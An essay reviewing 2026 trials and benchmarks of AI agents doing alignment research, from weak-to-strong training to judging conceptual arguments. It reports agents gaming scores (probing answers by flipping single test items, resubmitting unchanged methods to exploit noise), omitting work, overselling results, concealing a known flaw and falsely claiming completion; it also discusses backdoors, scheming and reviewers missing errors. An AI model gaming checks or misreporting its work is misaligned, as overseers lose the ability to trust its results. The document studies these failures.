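Agents beat human researchers on alignment problems that came with a score they could check as they worked. Given an open question about the personas of language models, agents wrote a paper, but the experts who had set the question rejected it. These tasks differ in much more than feedback, however. No trial gave agents the same alignment task both with an exact score and with only a person's verdict at the end. Two trials came closest, by limiting the number of score checks or using fewer benchmarks.

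| Task | Feedback during the work | Standard for success | Other feedback on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a strong model on a weak model's labels | Exact score, unlimited checks | A program's score | A limit on checks |
| Reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour | Scores on several benchmarks | Programs and AI judges | One benchmark instead of several |
| Finding features inside a model | Measurements of how features respond to text | Formulas and an AI judge | None |
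| Two training tasks and a blog post | A score for each submission | Programs, or an AI judge for the post | None on purpose |
| Small safety experiments | The agents' own checks and AI reviewers | The researcher who assigned them | None |
| A paper on an open question | AI reviews | Authors of a human paper on the same question | None |
| Choosing between research proposals | None | Safety researchers' ratings | None |
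| Rating critiques of arguments | None | Experts' ratings, mostly one person's | None |

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels training examples with many mistakes, and the researcher has to train a stronger model on those labels without teaching it the mistakes.

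Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training with the new method, and c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If w is 60%, s is 75% and c is 80%, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75.

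Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They chose their own experiments and shared results on a forum. Whenever they wanted a score, they sent their predictions to a server, which returned the PGR.

Factors other than research skill contributed to the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. Assuming eight-hour days, the two people worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also chose between methods using the same test examples that produced their final score, so keeping the best of hundreds of variations would have raised that score partly by luck.

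The agents also found ways to game the score. On a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, changing one answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points if the new answer is right and lowers it by the same amount if it is wrong. Agents used this to find the correct answers to the questions they were least sure of. Some trained a model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. In a version of the task about checking code, agents ran the code instead of learning from the weak model's labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

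Limiting score checks stopped the gaming only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, they rationed their checks and gamed the score anyway. Wen and colleagues describe how the limit affected gaming, but not how it affected the quality of the agents' legitimate methods, so we can't tell how much the agents' success depended on frequent scores.

On new data, which give a fairer test, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 at checking mathematical answers and 0.47 at checking code, about twice the human baseline for code. Their second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 in mathematics but made results on code worse. That method relied on the strong model's own guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

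The researchers also tried one method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. They tested only this method and suspect that they adapted it too simply. Anthropic stresses that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because the problem has a single objective measure of success.

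### Reducing known kinds of misbehaviour

The next experiment used feedback that was harder to game. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for ways to train models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, reward hacking and caving to a user's false beliefs. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small open-weight model. They could test each method with about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip.

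After each attempt, the agents got scores on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed. Raising a score from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. They took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

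The agents never saw the test questions or an additional benchmark that the researchers withheld. On all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the original model on the withheld benchmark. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

For a human comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, which the research team then ran. Their ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%.

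However, the people had one attempt and saw no scores, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, or about 20 attempts if they submitted at a steady pace over 48 hours. Their first ideas were therefore usually no better than the best person's, and much of their advantage may have come from repeated attempts. To test this, Chen and colleagues could let people see their scores and revise, or compare people's ideas with methods that agents propose before seeing any scores.

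Chen and colleagues narrowed the feedback in one test by having agents optimise for a single benchmark instead of several, and the agents' methods didn't generalise. This is the closest any of these trials came to worsening the feedback on the same alignment task. But the agents still got a quick numerical score, so we can't tell from this test how they would do without one. In another test, agents that couldn't read each other's results closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, but the researchers ran each version only once.

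An AI monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change the model only by writing training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, so the scores don't show that its version was nearly as well aligned overall.

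### Finding features inside a model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. One of its tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Portuguese text. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could search 131,072 candidate features and find the best one for each of 20 concepts.

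The agents wrote sample texts, and a tool measured which features responded to them and how strongly. For Portuguese, an agent might compare a Portuguese text with an English text about Portuguese, to rule out features that respond to the topic rather than the language. The agent then submitted one feature, and Tan and colleagues compared it with one that experts had chosen:

| Measure | Best agent's score | Expert feature's score |
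|---|---|---|
| Rank: how strongly the feature responds to the concept, relative to all other features | 75.4 | 100 |
| Selectivity: how well it separates the concept from similar or unrelated texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering: how much amplifying it makes the model express the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |

A different agent had the best score on each measure. Kimi K3 had the best overall average, 65.8, compared with 85.6 for the experts' features. A selectivity score of 92.9 means that in about 96% of comparisons, the feature responded more strongly to a text that expressed the concept than to one that didn't.

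The agents came closest to the experts on selectivity, which they could test with their own texts, and were furthest behind on steering, which the tool didn't let them test. We would expect this if the agents depended on feedback, but they also trailed on rank, which the tool did report, and they often misread the measurements they had. The experts also had an advantage on steering because some of their features came from public collections of features for steering models. Tan and colleagues could test the role of feedback by running the same tasks with a tool that lets agents try steering before they submit.

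Most interpretability research produces an explanation rather than a single feature, which makes it harder to grade. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares agents' explanations with those of human researchers on six published problems. It warns that expert explanations can be subjective, and that an agent may match them because it has memorized the original paper.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI evaluator that examines a project's code and data as well as its write-up. The evaluator agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. If reviewers miss that many problems, flawed research by agents could pass review.

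### Scores that miss the point

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects that the alignment team at Arcadia Impact gave to groups of four to six Claude agents. The agents typically worked for about 16 hours and received a score for each submission.

In the first project, the agents had to teach a model made-up combinations of concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the logs showed that one agent had decided the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions to exploit that noise.

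The second project was to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make the backdoor survive further training. The score was useless because the agents reached the maximum immediately, so they wrote harder tests of their own and eventually found a method that worked. The researchers consider this by far their most successful run, and a second run went similarly.

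In the third project, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. An AI judge scored the post. After about 150 submissions, the text had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that the judge's scores varied and kept resubmitting the same post, hoping for a higher score. When one agent restarted with a fresh memory, it began collecting new data from a research forum. It then lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to trying to raise its score.

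The Arcadia team suggests that agents did better research on the backdoor because they had no score left to raise. But they still had feedback, which they made themselves by testing whether a backdoor survived training. Feedback would be much harder to make for a blog post. The instructions for the post also told the agents what conclusion to reach, which the researchers suspect made gaming more likely.

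### Greenblatt's small safety projects

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tried to automate small safety research projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, using software that divided the work among agents. The system completed relatively straightforward tasks that would have taken a person without AI between a day and a few weeks.

At first, the main obstacle was that Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task. For example, when Greenblatt asked it to reproduce a paper on the reversal curse and test some further questions, it often left out substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. (The reversal curse is the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to fail when someone asks it what B is.) Greenblatt reduced the problem with checklists, smaller tasks and separate AI reviewers.

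The agents' poor taste and judgment then became the main obstacle. Greenblatt often compensated by making them do the project much more thoroughly, including a lot of low-value work. An agent that can't tell which experiments matter can run all of them, but only if they require few resources.

Redwood Research's April follow-up, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes how these models behaved on work that was hard to check. They oversold their results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. In one case, agents built a set of questions that were supposed to require several steps of reasoning, but each question gave away the answer to one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some examples, the agent presented them neatly without mentioning the flaw, though it identified the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

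AI reviewers helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled them. Runs in which the agent cheated could look better to a reviewer while accomplishing less. Greenblatt judged the models most harshly on conceptual and writing tasks, where they seemed to barely try.

These are one researcher's observations, without controlled comparisons or published success rates, and concern models now several versions old. Greenblatt also points out that long, unsupervised runs on very difficult tasks make such problems more common than in ordinary use. An AI company employee who commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* objected to its overall mood but not its particular claims.

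Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that these problems would shrink greatly within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, but expected them to persist on work where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the task.

### A research question judged by its authors

Recent models can reproduce a published alignment experiment, as the debate trial showed, but a researcher with an open question has no published method to follow. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

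One question, from researchers including staff at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other, which wasn't alignment research, was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model for tables usually handles. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running its model, and extra computing power for experiments.

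The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other scored 1, a "strong reject". The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own. The agent in the personas project also found that training a model to copy only the style of misaligned responses didn't make it misbehave more broadly, a result that interested the reviewers.

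But the agent committed to an approach much too early. It had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. After five hours, it had some positive results from the first method and dropped the others. It finished with almost two thirds of its budget for running the model unspent.

The agents could get feedback on drafts from a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, and from three outside reviewing tools. The separate reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the problems that human experts later did, such as hand-picked personality traits. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their data or methods. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which recommended accepting early drafts.

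These reviews gave much less guidance than a test score. They listed the worst problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. An agent that rethinks its whole research design may have to work for days before a reviewer can tell whether the change has helped. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

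The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also worked on it for months, while the agent had six days. But more time might not have helped much, since the agents didn't use the time they had. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

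### Judging proposals and arguments

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which research ideas are worth pursuing, a decision researchers have to make before running any experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

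Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences they still held strongly afterwards. The final test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which raised estimated agreement to 77%.

Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose the proposal researchers preferred 60% of the time. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. It scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. If those pairs are among the test's 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. The test leaves out the proposals researchers disagreed about most, so it doesn't measure how well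 models judge the hardest cases.

Experts in conceptual research can often agree that an argument is bad, even when they may never agree on the answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) collects 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target and whether its claims are correct.

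One position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this fails because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts rated this critique's strength 0, 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. A better critique is that the moral claim enters through the second premise, and all three experts gave it full marks for strength.

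*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which uses a version of the dataset, gives the weights for turning such errors into a score. The overall rating counts for 50%, centrality times strength for 20%, and correctness for 10%. Centrality and strength are multiplied because experts can reasonably divide the same objection between the two in different ways. Opus 4 also rated the bad critique fully correct, while the main expert rated its correctness 0. Its errors of 0.9 on centrality times strength and 1 on correctness add 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 to its total error, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the overall rating is included.

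More capable models generally agreed more with the experts, but reasoning at length before answering usually didn't help. One expert rated almost all the critiques, so the results depend heavily on that person's judgment. Models could also score well by recognising writing styles, since the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong.

Rating a short critique takes an expert about five to 15 minutes and is only a small part of conceptual research. The dataset gives only limited evidence of how well models write such arguments. Models wrote about half of the critiques, and theirs were disproportionately weak, but the researchers had chosen many of these because AI judges disagreed about them or had rated them too highly.

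## How far do these measurements carry over to alignment research?

Benchmark results are reasonable evidence about how well agents can improve an alignment method when they have a fixed score to aim at, because many benchmark tasks have the same form. They are much weaker evidence about how well agents can design a new safety test or judge an argument, because METR's suite has almost no tasks like these.

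### Rating four alignment tasks

Six of METR's 16 messiness factors concern feedback or success criteria, and we can use them to compare different kinds of alignment work. Consider four sample tasks:

- **Improve a method.** The agent has to reduce how often a model deceives people on a public benchmark. It can check its score as often as it likes, and researchers also test the result on a benchmark the agent never sees.
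- **Reproduce a paper.** The agent gets a published paper without its code, repeats the experiment and reports whether the finding holds. An expert grades the work.
- **Design a test for deception.** The agent has to design an experiment that shows whether a model is deceiving its users. Safety researchers decide whether the test is good enough to use.
- **Judge an argument.** A researcher asks the agent whether a colleague's objection to a safety plan is sound.

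The table applies Kwa and colleagues' definitions to these tasks. The ratings are only illustrative. METR hasn't rated these tasks, and another rater could reasonably disagree with several of the ratings.

| Factor | Improve a method | Reproduce a paper | Design a test | Judge an argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No provided verification | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limited resource, such as checks | No | No | No | No |
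| Difficult counterfactuals | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not purely automatic scoring | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-explicit scoring | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Implicit generalizability | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The first task gets its one point because a method could improve the benchmark score without making the model more honest elsewhere, and the hidden benchmark would reveal this. In the second task, the agent can compare its numbers with the published ones, but if they differ, it may struggle to tell whether it made a mistake or the original finding was fragile.

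The deception test has the most messy features. If the model behaves honestly, it may be honest or it may have recognised the test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an example of how an agent could spoil such an experiment. The agent might save the test in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model would learn the test's purpose from the name. A human researcher is unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it.

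The totals also depend on the task's setup. Suppose experts have already rated the colleague's objection using a rubric that the agent can read. A program could then compare the agent's rating with theirs, which would make the scoring automatic and explicit. The total for judging an argument would drop from 3 to 1, even though the argument would be just as hard to judge.

### Extending the line to a research paper

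By METR's estimate, a good research paper would be messier than any task behind its fitted line, which drops by 8.1 percentage points for each point on the full 16-factor score. If we extend the line to a task on which an agent of average success would succeed 50% of the time, judging by length alone, we get:

| Messiness score | Points taken off | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (suite average) | 0 | 50% |
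| 8 (highest in the suite) | 39 | 11% |
| 9 (research paper, low estimate) | 47 | 3% |
| 15 (research paper, high estimate) | 96 | −46% |

A success rate can't be negative, so the true relationship can't be a straight line all the way to a score of 15. The data don't show where it bends. For example, a logistic curve as steep as the line at 50% would give success rates of 17% at a score of 8, 13% at 9 and 2% at 15. At 8, the curve is only six percentage points above the line, a difference that would be hard to detect with so few messy tasks. At 9, the success rate on the curve is about four times that on the line.

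The real curve might also level off, because some factors overlap. A task may have no ready-made check, unclear scoring and a human grader all because nobody has worked out what a good answer looks like. Counting that problem three times could exaggerate the penalty.

The calculation therefore shows the limits of the line and is not a prediction that agents will fail at writing papers. Even METR's estimate of a paper's messiness spans six points, a difference of 49 percentage points on the line. A paper also consists of many smaller tasks, and an agent that can't write a good paper by itself may still be able to run most of the experiments, as the agent in the personas trial did.

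### The selection problem

Calculating a success rate requires a criterion for success, so a task can't go into a success-rate benchmark if experts can't agree on what counts as success. METR could broaden its narrow suite by adding messier tasks, but that wouldn't help with tasks that have no agreed criterion.

Suppose a research project has 100 tasks, and experts agree on what success means for 60 of them. If an agent succeeds on 48 of those 60, its success rate would be 80% on a benchmark that includes only the agreed tasks. One expert might think the agent did well on 30 of the other 40 tasks, and another on only 10. The overall rate would then be 78% or 58%, depending on whose standard is used, and running the agent more times wouldn't show which standard is right.

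The problem probably gets worse as agents improve. Evaluators need harder tasks to measure better agents, and Kwa and colleagues note that hard, realistic tasks often have success criteria so complex that a person has to do the grading. Evaluators who want automatic scoring will therefore tend to pick hard tasks with simple criteria.

Researchers who test agents on alignment work face the same choice. Anthropic decided to study known kinds of misbehaviour partly because public benchmarks already existed for many of them, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for harmful requests, and it contrasts this work with alignment research that is hard to supervise. The agents in that trial therefore succeeded on the part of alignment research that is easiest to measure.

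Whether a task has a usable criterion can also depend on who grades it. In METR's test on its own code, maintainers' scores for the agents' work correlated with one another at 88 to 91%, while contractors' scores correlated at only 50 to 60%. The maintainers presumably shared a clearer idea of what the project needed. Alignment is a young field, and some of its questions may have no equivalent group of graders.

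### Success rate and usefulness

Even where a success rate exists, an agent's usefulness also depends on whether people can tell its good results from its bad ones.

Suppose an agent produces 100 results, of which 60 are right. Reviewers accept 95% of the right results and 40% of the wrong ones, so they accept 57 right results and 16 wrong ones. About 22% of what they accept is wrong (16/73). If they accepted only 5% of the wrong results, they would let through just two, and about 3% of the accepted results would be wrong (2/59). In general:

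share of accepted results that are wrong = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Here p is the share of the agent's results that are right, a is the share of right results that reviewers accept, and b is the share of wrong results that they accept. With the more lenient reviewers, the agent would have to be right about 92% of the time, instead of 60%, to reduce the share of errors to 3%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training can make an agent's errors harder to catch. If developers reward an agent for work that human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain after training will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Suppose training raises the agent's success rate from 60% to 80%, but reviewers now accept 90% of its wrong results instead of 5%. If they accept 95% of right results throughout, then out of 100 results after training they will accept 76 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Errors rise from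 3% to 19% of accepted results, even though the agent has become more accurate.

These numbers are invented, but current models do sometimes present failures as successes. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests of their own models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. The rates should be lower on ordinary tasks, because the agent can usually succeed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues also say that most errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch.

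Reviewing takes time as well. METR's maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to score an agent's attempt. If a job takes a maintainer 20 minutes, an agent that succeeds one time in five saves little time, because five reviews take 17.5 minutes. Some claims also take far longer to check than to make. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose but which would take years to test. An agent that is right about such claims 60% of the time saves little work if people still have to check them all.

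Finally, errors can be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose the model is scheming, and each paper has a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting that it isn't. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers mislead is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of what drives the model's behaviour, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every paper misleading, the chance is at least one in ten. An agent's success rate on individual papers wouldn't reveal this difference.

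### Why conceptual work might lag

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" work, the main question is whether a score improved.
- In "normal science", people also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can run further experiments or check the mathematics.
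- In conceptual research, people have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing, and they don't get to see the right answer before they need to judge the work.

This definition depends on how people can check the research, not on the kind of thinking involved. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics. In alignment, conceptual research includes identifying possible threats, criticising safety plans that nobody can test yet and deciding how different pieces of evidence combine into a case that a system is safe.

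Carlsmith is most worried about automating conceptual work, because people have a poor record of evaluating it. Philosophers and political thinkers can disagree for centuries, whereas experts in the natural sciences have reached agreement on many questions. If people can't tell good conceptual work from bad, they can't easily train agents to do it or notice when agents do it badly.

Bowkis and colleagues emphasise that researchers may learn the outcome too late for it to help. Most 19th-century physicists wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but the mistake did little harm before experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to drop the idea. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may deploy it and cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers the error.

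The evidence that researchers disagree is fairly strong. In the trial of research proposals, experienced safety researchers' initial preferences agreed only 53% of the time. But this disagreement doesn't show that AI models are falling behind at conceptual work. Carlsmith says it isn't yet clear that conceptual research will be harder to automate. He considers current models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and points out that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments to finish.

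The most direct measurements come from a set of three benchmarks that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined into a single score:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight | Estimated best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments, which researchers compare with experts' ratings | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences, which should be consistent with each other | 20% | 100 |
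| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory | 20% | About 100 |

LMCA is a larger version of the dataset of rated critiques described earlier. A perfect judge would score only about 85 on it because the human ratings contain some noise. The best possible score on the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off.

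Models have made steady progress at judging conceptual arguments. But we can't tell whether they are progressing more slowly than at software, because points on this index and doublings of a time horizon have no common scale. The index also doesn't measure how well models come up with their own arguments.

Ease of grading alone doesn't explain the differences between the three benchmarks, either. DTBench has definite answers, and Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the questions right. ACCoRD is also easy to grade. If one copy of a model gives A a 30% chance and another gives A and B together a 40% chance, a program can detect the conflict. Yet the best models still score well below the maximum on ACCoRD. One possible reason is that each copy answers without seeing the other's answer, so the model gets no feedback even though the grading is exact.

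### Splitting tasks and turning them into experiments

The lag may be smaller if people can split a hard judgment into easier ones. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, a person may only have to decide the point the disagreement depends on. Carlsmith thinks such methods could help people evaluate research but doubts that they will always be enough. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, even if someone divided the job into small pieces and AI systems debated each one.

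*ArgGYM* (2026) splits reasoning about conflicting arguments into 12 tasks that a program can grade. In a simple case, argument A supports a conclusion, B defeats A, and C defeats B, so A stands again. Models often got substantial parts of an answer right without solving the whole task, and they did worse when the arguments formed longer chains or interacted more. The program can work out what follows from a list of which arguments defeat which, but the hard part of real alignment research is often deciding whether one argument defeats another.

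Bowkis and colleagues raise two similar problems with splitting up safety assessments. Some of the pieces still require difficult judgments, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. People also have to recombine the pieces, and existing methods don't deal well with related errors, such as those in the ten papers that shared a theory.

Researchers can turn some conceptual questions into experiments. Carlsmith notes that people could once only argue about whether an AI system might pretend to be aligned, but can now test some of those ideas on real models. To test whether AI can help people judge work beyond their expertise, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people find more of them with AI help. They could also ask physicists who don't know string theory to use AI to reproduce recent results that the AI hasn't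 seen.

Wei argues more generally that preparation can make a task much easier to check. Anyone with an answer key can grade answers to a competition mathematics problem. But someone has to know the answer to write the key, and alignment researchers often don't know it.

The misbehaviour trial is good evidence that turning vague worries into benchmark scores can work, since the agents' improvements carried over to a benchmark they hadn't seen. However, someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks measure deception. Bowkis and colleagues make the same objection to training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, getting better at predicting their results may not help.

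### Expert judgment

Experts can give useful feedback on an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion, which is why Cooper and colleagues collected ratings of critiques. For example, one objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total well-being, is that it runs into trouble when well-being is infinite. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that this objection is nearly irrelevant to a version of the theory explicitly limited to finite cases.

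In one example, four experts rated an objection to approval voting, a system in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The objection was that voters still have to think strategically about which candidates to approve. The experts' overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That is a single hand-picked example, but the experts also agreed fairly well on a larger sample. According to Epoch AI, the estimated best score of 85 on LMCA corresponds to a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' average ratings. The estimate relies on about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that raters in other research on argument quality generally agree only moderately, which many researchers attribute to the task's subjectivity.

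The higher agreement on LMCA could come from its detailed rubric, its raters' expertise, or their working together and sharing assumptions. The index's creators could test the last explanation by asking qualified people outside their group to rate the same arguments with the same rubric.

Expert ratings also seem to work as a training signal. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training a model on them made it substantially better at predicting how experts would rate unseen critiques. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't only learned to recognise writing styles. Most of the improvement came from spotting weak critiques, many of them written by models.

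A judge that can only spot weak arguments could still be valuable, because the big improvement in the earlier calculation came from rejecting more of the wrong results, not from ranking the right ones. But the experiment doesn't show that experts' ratings are correct. If experts share a mistaken assumption, a model trained on their judgments will probably learn it too, and the experts' agreement won't reveal the mistake.

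### Transfer from checkable work

Models might also become good at conceptual work through training on other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. On this view, as developers train models on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks, their skills will carry over to tasks that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues accept that models already do well at some work without clear criteria, such as writing, but argue that this isn't good evidence of transfer. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on it directly.

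The rise in conceptual reasoning scores is consistent with transfer, since generally more capable models also tend to judge arguments better. But outsiders don't know how much of the models' training involved philosophy or argument, so direct practice could explain some of the improvement.

These measurements may carry over to alignment research only to a limited extent, since thinking at length usually didn't help models rate critiques. Cooper and colleagues measured how often each model ranked two critiques in the wrong order, counting bigger mistakes more heavily. Random guessing gave an error of 0.173. Thinking changed Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. Their best guess was that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and coding, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

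The comparison may instead show only that extra reasoning added little, because the models wrote out some reasoning before giving their ratings even with thinking turned off. The researchers also found that adding examples to the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes. Since these models are more than a year old, the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Carlsmith suggests testing transfer with problems of increasing difficulty. Researchers could train a model on easy physics problems, see how well it does on harder ones that they can still check, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. The prediction is the weak step, because the problems they can't check may differ from the others in ways the experiment can't reveal.

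In an April post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt raised the estimated chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Greenblatt raised it because agents had been surprisingly successful on large, easily checked software projects, but still thought full automation by then was unlikely.

### How much conceptual work is necessary?

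A lag in conceptual work would matter less if most of the necessary alignment research were empirical. Carlsmith expects that making superintelligent AI safe will require a good deal of conceptual work, but is cautiously optimistic that, without major conceptual advances, people can first build an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building it might mainly take a great deal of the empirical research people already do, which agents could help with. People could then use agents to run many experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work.

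Bowkis and colleagues think this plan could fail even if the agents never sabotage it. At each stage, someone has to decide whether the evidence shows that the next system is safe to use, and Carlsmith agrees that this decision is partly conceptual. Even if agents do nearly all the experiments well, neither people nor agents may be able to make that decision reliably.
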